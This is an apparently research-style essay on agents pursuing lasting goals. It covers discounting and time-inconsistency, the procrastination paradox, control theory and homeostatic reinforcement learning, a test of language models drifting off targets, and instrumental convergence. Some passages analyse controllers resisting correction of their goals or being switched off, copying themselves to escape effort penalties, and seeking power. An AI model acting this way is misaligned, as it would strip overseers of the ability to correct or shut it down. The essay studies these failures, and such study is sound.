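For a week, the grower plans to secure the satisfied state. On day 8 the grower changes the plan, and on day 9 burns the fuel. A grower who foresaw this on day 7 would willingly lock the fuel away.

With geometric discounting and γ = 0.9, saving the fuel is worth 9 on day 9 and burning it is worth 2. Both values shrink by the same factor when judged from day 0, so the grower plans to save and does. With γ = 0.6, saving is worth only 1.5, so the grower burns the fuel, as planned from the start.

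The change of mind can also repeat forever. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who can either endure the hardship of quitting and later die peacefully, or keep smoking and die painfully. With non-geometric discounting, the smoker keeps postponing the planned date and never quits.

### Which weightings are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter let the weights depend on the agent's age as well as the delay. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a number αₖ such that

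dₖ(t) = αₖ · d₁(t) for every t ≥ k.

The weights may all grow or shrink by the same factor as the agent ages, but their ratios must not change. Suppose step 10 counts twice as much as step 11 at one age and three times as much at another, and the agent can choose between a reward of 0.4 at step 10 and a reward of 1 at step 11. In units of step 11's weight, the two options are worth 0.8 and 1 at the first age and 1.2 and 1 at the second, so the agent switches from preferring the later reward to preferring the earlier one.

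The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only scheme that passes if the weights depend only on the delay. But weights that depend on the date can follow almost any curve. With weights of 1/(1 + t)² counted from day 0, the grower would have saved the fuel, because the comparison on day 9 would still have been 0.020 against 0.095.

In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) sees some appeal in curves of this kind. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), an agent of age k puts half of its remaining weight on roughly the next k steps, so it looks further ahead as it gets older without becoming inconsistent.

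| Weighting | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, fixed γ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, counted from the present | No | Yes | No |
| Only the next m steps count | No | Yes | No |
| Only steps up to a fixed date count | No | No | Yes |
| 1/(1 + t)², counted from a fixed date | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric, but γ varies from day to day | Yes | No | No |

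Lattimore and Hutter show that if the weights change only slightly over time, the agent loses only a little by changing its plans, as judged at the start. Rounding errors in a geometric scheme therefore do little harm.

### Looking a fixed distance ahead

An agent that counts only the next m steps has a window that moves forward with each step. Suppose the agent earns n/(n + 1) for starting the earlier repair, which improves with preparation, at step n. With a window of two steps, it compares 1/2 for starting at step 1 with 2/3 for starting at step 2, and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. Lattimore and Hutter use these rewards to show that such an agent can postpone forever and earn nothing.

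With a longer window, the agent still keeps putting off the start, because the best time to start is always the last step in view, and the view extends one step further at each step. A fixed end date helps because the agent then starts on that date. Discounting also helps, as with the devil's offer.

If we move the fixed end date further away, though, the agent starts later and later, and in the limit it never starts. Hutter sums this up by saying that immortal agents are lazy. The moving window also leads to endless delay, but for a different reason. Each plan has a definite date, but the agent never carries it out.

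An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat its later selves as other players in a game. With the two-step window, one stable arrangement is to start at any even step it reaches and wait at any odd one. The agent waits at step 1 because it expects to start at step 2. It starts at step 2 because it expects its next self to wait, and anything later is outside the window. It then earns 2/3 instead of nothing. Starting at odd steps and waiting at even ones is just as stable but earns only 1/2, so the agent's selves also have to settle on the same arrangement.

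Chess programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious problems of this sort seem rare in games. They presume this is because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

### The procrastination paradox

The plain persistence goal causes none of these reversals. A policy's chance of success is an average of its chances after each possible beginning, so a policy that is best overall is also best after any beginning that has some chance of occurring. The step from which the agent reads the goal doesn't matter either, because dropping a finite number of early steps from a history doesn't change whether the state eventually stays satisfied. By contrast, a resolution to smoke at most one more cigarette *from now on* depends on when the smoker reads it. If the smoker applies it afresh each morning, it always permits a cigarette that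 day.

But the persistence goal doesn't penalise delay, so starting a repair today scores the same as starting it tomorrow if it would work equally well on either day. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky described the procrastination paradox, which shows how an agent reasoning from this tie can keep putting off the repair and never start it.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version in which an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't mind when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its next self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it doesn't need to press now. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them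 presses the button. The same thing can happen if the button starts a repair that keeps the greenhouse right forever.

The argument depends on self-trust. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with a default action, here pressing the button. It does something else only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the alternative is at least as good. To justify waiting, it must move from "my next self will have a proof that this is fine" to "this will be fine". For that, T needs the principle

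if T proves φ, then φ is true,

for every relevant statement φ. Löb's theorem says that if a theory of this kind proves the principle for some φ, it already proves φ itself. A theory that trusts all its own proofs therefore proves everything, including the false statement that the button will be pressed.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove the principle, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. But for the same reason it can't justify obviously harmless changes to its own program, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents are inconsistent if they trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning, and may put tasks off forever if they trust their future selves without reason.

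*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on an AI research forum, reconstructs the paradox without formal proofs. Let Bᵢ mean "the agent presses the button at step i or later". Then Bᵢ is true exactly when the agent presses at step i or Bᵢ₊₁ is true. Suppose the agent must press whenever it isn't certain of Bᵢ₊₁. It can believe every Bᵢ and never press, without any two of its beliefs conflicting. The discussion of the post compares this to a proof by induction that has no starting point, since each belief is supported only by the next one and never by an actual press.

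### Ways to restore trust

One fix is to make the chain of trust finite. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series of theories, each of which justifies trusting the one below it but not itself. An agent that starts with the seventh can hand over to a successor that uses the sixth, and so on down to ordinary set theory, where the last agent must press the button. This allows at most seven delays, but it also means the agent can justify only seven changes to its program.

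Another series of theories never ends, because each theory proves that the next is correct. The proof covers only statements of the form "for every step n, such-and-such is true up to step n", where a computer can check each case. "The greenhouse is right at every step" has this form. The persistence goal doesn't, because it requires only that there be *some* step after which the greenhouse is always right. Adding a deadline, as in "the greenhouse is right at every step from 100 onwards", gives the goal the required form and also rules out endless delay.

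A third remedy, mentioned in the forum post, is to make utility continuous so that very late actions hardly matter. But as we saw, no continuous utility fits a persistence goal in general.

Reasoning with probabilities avoids Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, if the world responds only to its outward behaviour. But realistic agents have to work out some decisions as they go. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, the first proof assumes that its separate choices can't get stuck in a combination worse than another available one. The paper calls this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". A theorem about strict preferences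 is also little help with ties, which cause the trouble here.

It is unclear how much the paradox matters in practice. One participant in the forum discussion finds it hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem so unlikely. A small risk also breaks the tie between pressing the button now and waiting. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down at each step, waiting once lowers the best possible chance of success to 0.999999, so it should press the button now.

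### Whether an agent would keep the goal

An agent might also replace its goal altogether. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would guard against this, because the best way to maximise a utility is to keep maximising it rather than another. If someone gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, its future actions would work against what it values now.

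*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates a change to that goal. Suppose the greenhouse controller can switch to a goal that counts every temperature as satisfied. If it judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, it makes the switch and lets the greenhouse freeze. If it judges by its present goal but overlooks how the switch would alter its later actions, it is indifferent and may switch by accident. It reliably refuses only if it judges by its present goal and foresees those effects. The paper proves these results for discounted utilities, but a controller that maximises the chance of lasting warmth has the same reason to refuse. It would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistaken goal.

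Omohundro allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a desire for revenge because a credible threat deters attackers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a defeated system might accept a change that preserves some of its goals if the alternative is destruction. Contentment may be another exception. If being content means having what one wants, wanting less is one way to become content, and a person who gives up an ambition for this reason is still pursuing contentment.

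Omohundro's argument explains why an agent with a fixed goal would keep it, but not why minds should have fixed goals in the first place. Human goals change, often in ways that people welcome, and this hasn't stopped humans from becoming highly capable. One reply is that even an agent with shifting goals has a reason to fix them, since it is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps it. But the agent would want to fix different goals at different times, so the goal it ends up keeping need not be the one it started with.

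The argument is also weaker for an agent with several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if self-preservation helps with one goal, it may not help with the agent's goals taken together. The same seems true of preserving a goal. A parent who wants lasting contentment might give up that wish if it got in the way of caring for a child.

People also often drop a goal once they have met it. A student who has earned a diploma stops trying to earn one and loses nothing by this, because no later change of mind can undo the success. Success at a persistence goal, however, is never complete. Unless contentment maintains itself, someone who stops caring about it may lose it, so while they still have the goal, they have a reason to protect their interest in it, perhaps through habits or promises. Someone who becomes content and then happily loses interest may have wanted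 only to *become* content. Until a person is content, the goals of becoming content and staying content require much the same actions, so they may not know which one they have.

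## Holding a level: set points in control, biology and language models

Control engineers build machines that reach a condition and stay in it, and they routinely write this goal as a cost function to minimise. A *set point* is the level at which a controller should hold some variable, such as 20 °C in a greenhouse. The set point is *asymptotically stable* under a controller if small deviations from it stay small and all deviations shrink towards zero over time. A temperature deviation that halves at every step never reaches zero, but it eventually comes within half a degree and stays there. If being within half a degree counts as satisfied, the controller meets the persistence goal.

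### A distance that keeps falling

The usual way to prove stability is to find a *Lyapunov function*, a measure V(x) of distance from the goal that is zero at the set point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step that starts away from the set point. For any given band around the set point, V must also fall by more than some fixed positive amount on each step that starts outside the band, so that it can't level off early. If a controller halves the deviation x at each step, V = x² is a Lyapunov function, because it drops to a quarter of its value each time. A Lyapunov function supplies both halves of the earlier method for proving a persistence goal, because V keeps falling and never rises.

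Penalising deviation produces such a function automatically. Suppose each step costs g(x, u), which is positive whenever x isn't zero and grows with the deviation. Let V(x) be the *cost-to-go*, the lowest total cost that any controller can achieve from x onwards. If u is the best correction and x⁺ the deviation it leads to, then

V(x) = g(x, u) + V(x⁺), so V(x⁺) = V(x) − g(x, u).

At each step, the cost-to-go falls by exactly that step's cost. The argument works only if some controller has a finite total cost, just as Ramsey needed the sum of shortfalls from Bliss to be finite.

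### Discounting can let the level go

With a discount factor γ, the equation becomes V(x) = g(x, u) + γV(x⁺), which gives

V(x⁺) = (V(x) − g(x, u))/γ.

Dividing by γ counteracts the fall in V. V now falls only if the cost just incurred is more than (1 − γ)V(x), so an agent that keeps its immediate cost low by deferring a large cost may drift away from the set point.

Take a greenhouse in which any deviation doubles at each step unless the controller acts:

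x⁺ = 2x + u, with cost x² + u² per step.

The cost-to-go has the form Px² for some number P. The best correction minimises x² + u² + γP(2x + u)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

x⁺ = 2x/(1 + γP), where P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP).

The deviation shrinks only if γP is above 1. When γP = 1, the second equation gives P = 1 + 4/2 = 3, so γ = 1/3. Since γP rises with γ, the best policy settles at the set point if and only if γ exceeds 1/3.

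| γ | Factor by which the deviation changes per step | Deviation after ten steps, starting from 1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.00007 °C |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.0002 °C |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.04 °C |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 °C |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 25 °C |

The agent in the last row is acting optimally for its own objective. Its deviation grows by 38% per step, so the cost grows by 91%, but each step counts only a fifth as much as the one before. The weighted cost therefore falls by 62% per step, and the total stays small even as the greenhouse overheats.

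One can often show that γ is high enough without solving the whole problem. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016) prove in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* that the set point is stable if V(x) is never more than C times the lowest possible cost of a step at x, for some C below 1/(1 − γ). This test is stricter than necessary. In the greenhouse, it guarantees stability only for γ above 3/4, although 1/3 is enough. In the paper's two-variable example, the test works for γ above 0.846, but the state settles for any γ above about 0.311.

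A higher γ doesn't always help keep a system at its set point. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the best policy is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. The system in the example returns to the set point if left alone. An agent with a very low γ hardly acts on it, while one with a slightly higher γ acts enough to destabilise it.

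*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) assumes, roughly, that some controller can bring the state to the set point at a reasonable cost, and that the cost can't stay low while the state stays far away. It proves that, for any range of starting points and any tolerance, optimal control with any γ close enough to 1 brings the state within that tolerance of the set point and keeps it there. This is a persistence goal whose satisfied state is being within the tolerance. As with the rewards for unknown worlds, how close γ must be to 1 depends on the system.

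### From the controller back to the cost

We can also work backwards from a controller that holds a level to a cost function that it minimises. According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), Rudolf Kalman founded this subject, *inverse optimality*, by asking whether every stabilising controller of a linear system is optimal for some meaningful cost function. His paper on the question appeared in 1964.

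The question would be trivial without the word "meaningful", since every policy is optimal for some reward. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) requires a cost that is zero when the state is at the set point and the controls are at rest, and positive otherwise. In its example, a vehicle must drive to a point and stop. The cost of driving forward becomes infinite at the target, which discourages the vehicle from leaving.

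The greenhouse shows that the answer to Kalman's question is no, at least for the simplest costs. Let the controller apply u = −kx, so that the next deviation is (2 − k)x. This settles for any k between 1 and 3. Now look for an undiscounted cost qx² + u², with q above zero, that makes the controller optimal. The same algebra as before gives

q = P(P − 3)/(P + 1), where P = k/(2 − k).

So q is positive only if k lies between 1.5 and 2. A controller with k = 1.6 is optimal for the cost 0.8x² + u². One with k = 1.1 also settles, removing a tenth of the deviation at each step, but it would need a negative q, which would make the cost fall as the greenhouse's temperature moved away from the set point.

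If we allow discounting, the sluggish controller with k = 1.1 is optimal for a sensible cost, x² + u² with γ of about 0.38. But the controller with k = 1.6 is then optimal for more than one cost, including 0.8x² + u² without discounting and x² + u² with γ of about 0.95, so we can't infer from its behaviour whether it gives less weight to deviation or to the future. A controller with k = 2.5, which overshoots the set point at every step, is optimal for none of these costs.

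In 1996, Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović extended inverse optimality to nonlinear systems with disturbances. They showed that, for a broad class of these systems, a suitable Lyapunov function is the cost-to-go of a meaningful optimisation problem that treats the disturbance as an opponent. Engineers value this result because computing a controller directly from a cost is often too hard when a nonlinear system has more than a few variables. They can instead design a controller that holds the level and work out the cost afterwards.

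Grüne (2021) argues in *Dissipativity and optimal control* that a cost function is worth finding even when the controller already works, because optimal controllers have other useful properties, above all robustness. In the greenhouse, the temperature settles for any k between 1 and 3, but every controller that is optimal for an undiscounted cost has k between 1.5 and 2. With these optimal controllers, the temperature still returns to 20 °C if the heater delivers two-thirds or one and a half times the intended correction. With k = 1.1, it fails to settle if the heater delivers 10% too little.

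Robustness matters because a controller's model of the world is never exact. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that are optimal for a model but run on a real system that differs from it. The paper proves that the set point stays stable if the model's error is small and shrinks in proportion to the deviation from the set point and the controller's correction. The guarantee holds however far ahead the controller plans, and it covers discounted costs if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. If the model is also slightly wrong at the set point, the state settles near the set point instead of at it.

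Random disturbances weaken the conclusion further. In *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove *recurrence* for systems with randomness and discounting, meaning that the state keeps returning to a region around the set point. In temporal logic this is □◇p, not ◇□p, as one would expect from the earlier result about weather that can disturb the greenhouse by any amount.

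### When a running payoff leads to a steady state

So far the cost has named the set point. A company that maximises profit has no set point written into its goal, yet it may settle at a steady level of output. The condition under which this happens is called *strict dissipativity*. Let r(x, u) be the payoff of a step and r* the payoff per step of staying at some steady state x*. The condition requires a function λ(x), which acts like a store of energy and can't fall below some fixed level, such that

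r(x, u) ≤ r* + λ(x) − λ(x⁺) − α(distance from x to x*),

where α is zero at zero and grows with the distance. An agent can beat the steady payoff for a while, but only by running down the store, and every step away from x* carries a loss.

Adding this up over T steps gives

total payoff ≤ T·r* + λ(start) − λ(end) − (sum of the losses).

The store can contribute only a finite amount, but the losses add up without limit if the agent stays away from x*. Over a long enough period, the agent therefore does best to spend most of its time near x*. Economists call this the *turnpike property*, after the American word for a motorway, because on a long journey it is quicker to drive to the motorway, even if it is out of the way, and stay on it until near the end.

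Grüne's first example is an investor who holds x in a company, receives 5x^0.34 a period later, and divides this between consumption and the next investment. The investor's payoff is the logarithm of consumption. The best steady investment is about 2.23, which leaves 4.34 to consume in every period. With a fixed end date, the best plan is to move quickly to 2.23, stay near it, and then consume everything as the end approaches. A later end date lengthens the time spent near 2.23 and barely changes the beginning and end.

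In a second example, the deviation x doubles at each step if uncorrected, as in the greenhouse, but the agent is penalised only for its corrections, u². If nothing limits x, the agent does best by doing nothing, and x grows without bound. If the agent must keep x between −2 and 2, x stays close to zero most of the time, because the corrections needed there are smallest. For a limited x and an endless future, *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) finds that the best policy multiplies x by 1/(2γ) at each step. The deviation therefore settles at zero for any γ above 1/2, even though the penalty does not depend on x.

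The marathon runner from the beginning, whose metric rewards beating the previous day's time, fails the condition. A cycle of slipping back and improving returns the runner to the same state, so the store ends where it began and can't account for any gain. Yet the cycle scores higher than steady running. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) states that, apart from technical conditions, strict dissipativity holds exactly when staying at the steady state is the best way to run the system, and exactly when the controller it studies makes the system settle there. If the system doesn't settle, some other pattern, such as a cycle, performs better.

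The payoff also determines where the system settles, and discounting can move that level. If the investor discounts with γ = 0.9, the best rule is to reinvest 0.34 × 0.9 of each return, and the investment settles at about 1.90 instead of 2.23. When a cost has two dips of different depths, discounting can also change which one the agent heads for. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021) gives an example in which the range of starting points that lead to each dip depends on γ. Someone who wants to hold a particular level therefore can't rely on a payoff that just happens to favour it.

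A final departure like the investor's spending spree would defeat a persistence goal, but an agent that keeps replanning never carries it out. In *model predictive control*, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from the new state. Every plan may end by leaving the steady state, but that end is always the same distance in the future, so the agent keeps postponing the departure, just as the agent with a moving window kept postponing a repair in the earlier example. One flaw remains in Grüne's simulations. Unless the designer adds a condition on how plans must end, the state settles near the steady state rather than at it, and gets closer as the plans get longer.

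### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Animals also hold levels, of body temperature, water and blood sugar among others, and biologists call this *homeostasis*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, ask how it fits with the theory that animals learn by maximising reward. They define a *drive* D, the distance of the body's internal state from its set point, and let the reward of an action be the drop in drive:

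rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁.

Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because it brings the body closer to the set point, and punishing to one that is already full. If D is the square of the deviation, going from 4 units of hunger to 3 gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7, while going from 2 to 1 gives only 4 − 1 = 3, so the same meal is more rewarding to the hungrier animal.

Added up without discounting, these rewards telescope:

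(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Only the start and the end matter, as with the earlier rewards for arriving and leaving. An animal that nearly starves and then recovers earns as much as one that was never in danger. With discounting, each Dₜ after the first appears twice, once with weight γᵗ and once with weight −γᵗ⁻¹, and over an endless history with bounded drive the sum becomes

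D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Dₜ, summed from t = 1.

Since D₀ is fixed, maximising discounted reward is the same as minimising discounted deviation. Suppose the drive starts at 10. On one path it falls to 5 and then 0. On another it rises to 20, then falls to 10 and then 0. Without discounting, the total reward is 10 on both paths. With γ = 0.9, it is 9.5 on the first and 7.1 on the second.

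Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount in order to stay stable. This depends on defining reward as a *drop* in drive. An agent penalised by its drive D at every step has a reason to keep the drive low even without discounting, as in Ramsey's criterion. Discounting also brings back the problem of the burning greenhouse, because an agent that minimises discounted deviation doesn't always settle. The equivalence is sound, but it links reward to a kind of stability that gives later deviations less weight.

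The theory does explain behaviour that a simple thermostat model can't. In a 1980 experiment, rats received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns the same response, because warming up early reduces the total deviation even though it first moves the temperature away from the set point.

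The theory also suggests that an extra reward can shift the level an agent holds. Suppose tasty food gives a bonus T on top of the reward for reducing drive, and each portion moves the internal state by K. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, the rewards are exactly those of an animal whose set point is higher by T/(2K). In the simulation, the agent overeats and then holds the higher level as steadily as it would have held the original. A designer who adds a small bonus to a set-point reward, such as one for speed or for pleasing a user, may shift the set point in the same way.

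Later work has applied the framework to other cases. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for example, applies it to the appetite for salt. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated variable. Extending it to rewards such as company or novelty is an open problem, and contentment may be harder still, since nobody has identified a single bodily level that it maintains.

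### Matching a preferred distribution

The free-energy theory of the neuroscientist Karl Friston is a rival account that does not use reward. In this theory, an organism has a probability distribution p over the states it expects to occupy, given the kind of creature it is. It acts to avoid *surprise*, defined as −ln p(state). For a fish, being on dry land is very surprising in this sense.

Keramati and Gutkin show how to translate between the two accounts. If p is proportional to e^(−D), then surprise, −ln p, equals the drive D plus a constant, so the set point is the least surprising state. They still see a difference in method, because their agent has to compute rewards and learn from them, while Friston's adjusts its beliefs and actions by approximate statistical inference.

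There is also a difference in the goal. *Active inference*, the part of Friston's theory that deals with action, is often formulated as making the distribution q of states that the agent will occupy match the preferred distribution p. The mismatch is

Σ q ln(q/p) = (average surprise) − (entropy of q),

where entropy measures how spread out q is. Suppose p gives "right" a probability of 0.9 and "cool" 0.1. A greenhouse that is always right has an average surprise of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and one that is cool a tenth of the time has about 0.33. An agent that minimises surprise keeps the greenhouse right. An agent that minimises mismatch lets it turn cool a tenth of the time, since that brings the mismatch to zero.

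This may be a fair description of an animal, because a healthy body temperature varies. It is wrong for a persistence goal unless p gives unsatisfied states zero probability, which makes even a single lapse infinitely surprising. An agent that starts in an unsatisfied state would then face infinite surprise immediately, so p has to apply only from some later time, which again raises the question of when "from now on" begins.

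### Language models asked to hold a level

Controllers and simulated animals maximise the reward their designers give them. A language model that reads about a target in its instructions might not. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with four simple text tasks:

- keep one quantity at a target while it fluctuates at random;
- keep two independent quantities at their targets;
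- harvest a resource without exhausting it;
- divide ten units of consumption per step between two goods, each worth less the more one has of it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each ran every task ten times, with 100 steps per run. After each step, the model received the new state and its reward, which correctly fell when a quantity went above its target.

Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two, they often held both levels for a while and then began to raise one without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini was already about 300 units above the second target by step 30. It then added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and so on with a few interruptions. At step 99 it added 325 and was 10,984 units above the target. In another run, it kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then added three or four units to one of them at most steps and ended 227 units above its target.

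The fourth task failed in a similar way. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its ten units fairly evenly, then shifted towards the first good, and by step 11 was giving it all ten. It finished with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to balance the two goods improved results considerably but didn't prevent every failure. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split and by step 6 was putting all ten units into the second good.

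*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on their research, adds that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models which went wrong usually did not recover. The failures came long before the conversation filled the models' context windows, so a lack of memory doesn't explain them. One hypothesis is that the models default to unbounded maximisation. Another is that they copy the pattern of their recent actions.

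The examples seem to fit copying at least as well as a tendency to maximise. Amounts of 15, 20 and 25 form a series that is easy to continue, and a run of identical choices is even easier. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku restricted itself to the amounts 0 and 7 for no apparent reason, and GPT-4o mini repeated a needless cycle of small harvests in the third task, though neither habit maximises anything. One could test the two explanations by restarting a failing run from the same state without the record of earlier actions. A model that was copying itself should recover, while one with a standing tendency to maximise should continue as before.

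The test used only ten runs per task, and the 2025 paper gives examples of failures but no failure rates or total scores. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the results are poor evidence about how current models would behave. A 100-step run can show that a model loses a level, but a model that holds one for all 100 steps might still lose it later.

The failures are also not evidence against writing the goal as a reward. The rewards in these tasks were correct, and a policy that maximised them would have stayed near both targets. The models received the reward as text, but the set-up did not train them to maximise it.

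## What a maximiser does once the state is reached

Suppose the greenhouse is at 20 °C and its controller has exactly the right objective, to maximise the chance that the temperature stays there for good. Whether the controller then stops acting depends on the probability it assigns to the temperature lasting, and on what else it could do to raise that probability.

### The cauldron

In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares uses a scene from the film *Fantasia* to show why a maximiser may keep acting after it reaches its goal. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so extra water has no value in itself. But if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it keeps fetching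 water, because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might require the water to stand slightly above the brim. Each pail makes success a little more likely and uses up nothing the broom values.

Soares finds two faults in the broom's design. Its utility omits other outcomes that Mickey cares about, such as a flooded workshop (−10) and a death (−1,000,000). The broom also maximises *expected* utility. Although the utility can't exceed 1, the broom can nearly always find a way to bring its expected value closer to 1.

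The indicator utility of a persistence goal has the same form, and "forever" makes the problem worse. No observation can confirm that a state will last, whereas the broom can at least check the cauldron. Threats also add up over time. Suppose the greenhouse has a 0.1% chance each year of breaking down for good, and the controller could remove this risk.

| How long the greenhouse must stay right | Chance of success with the risk | Gain from removing it |
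|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 100 years | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 years | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| Forever | 0 | 1 |

A controller with a one-year goal has little reason to remove this small risk. A controller with an endless goal has as much reason to remove it as to prevent certain failure today. If the temperature depends on the controller's work, being switched off is also a risk, so the controller has a reason to prevent that too.

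### Adding a cost of effort

The obvious remedy is to make effort costly. Suppose the quick repair has a 10% chance of failure, and each unit of extra effort halves the chance that remains. If each unit costs c, the agent maximises

(chance of success) − c × (units of effort).

The kth unit raises the chance of success by 0.1/2ᵏ, so the agent stops when this falls below c.

| Cost per unit | Units of effort | Remaining chance of failure |
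|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 1.25% |
| 0.001 | 6 | 0.16% |
| 0.000001 | 16 | 0.00015% |
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 0 |

Even a tiny penalty on effort makes the agent stop, and making the penalty a thousand times smaller adds only ten units of effort. But this assumes that each unit does a fixed amount of work. Suppose the agent can use one unit to copy its own program without the penalty, and the copy can make failure almost impossible. With c = 0.001, the agent then gets a utility of about 0.999, compared with 0.992 for doing six units of work itself, so it has a reason to create the copy. The designer can prevent this by penalising the agent for its copy's effort as well, but must then define which of the world's later activity counts as the agent's doing.

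Penalising effort also causes trouble when the state needs upkeep. Suppose each year brings a 10% risk of permanent loss, and each unit of effort that year halves the risk. For satisfaction to have any chance of lasting forever, the yearly risks must add up to a finite total, so the yearly effort must grow without limit. The total penalty is then infinite, while success is worth only 1, so the agent does best to give up at once. Discounting the penalties makes their total finite but weakens the restraint over time. If we discount by 1% a year from a fixed date, the penalty for effort in year 1,000 is about 0.00004 times the penalty for the same effort at the start, and the agent eventually becomes willing to use almost any amount of effort.

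Penalising effort works best when a finite amount of work secures the state permanently, as when a greenhouse in a mild climate needs only a well-placed window.

### Power as a means to almost any end

The cauldron is an example of what Nick Bostrom called *instrumental convergence* in 2012. Certain means would raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists survival, resources, information and better thinking among the usual candidates, and notes that most or all of them are forms of power. A controller with the goal of maintaining 20 °C forever could benefit from more fuel, a spare boiler and protection against being switched off.

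Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's statement combines two claims, that power would help an agent achieve its goal and that the agent would pursue power. The first may be true without the second, because the agent may have other goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that has only the plain persistence goal, since it has nothing to weigh against that goal. It does suggest that such an agent would be unusual.

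Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the claim a mathematical form. They work with finite MDPs in which each state has a reward, and define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted reward obtainable from s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and the average E runs over the reward functions the agent might have. Power is thus the average ability to achieve goals. Suppose rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of ½. A state from which it can either stay or move for good to one other state has a power of ⅔, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

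They then ask what *most* reward functions favour, defining "most" by exchanging rewards between states. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward and can settle forever in room A, room B or a switched-off state. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these places in six ways. The switched-off state has the highest reward in only two of them, so the agent avoids being switched off in the other four. With more rooms, a smaller share of assignments favours switching off. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for most reward functions, agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any given state, and so tend to avoid shutdown when it is a single state with no exit.

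The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent fully observes. They also require the options on one side to match some of the options on the other, state for state, and irregular randomness can prevent this. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it. They add that designers don't choose rewards blindly, though rewards that avoid the tendency may still be hard to find.

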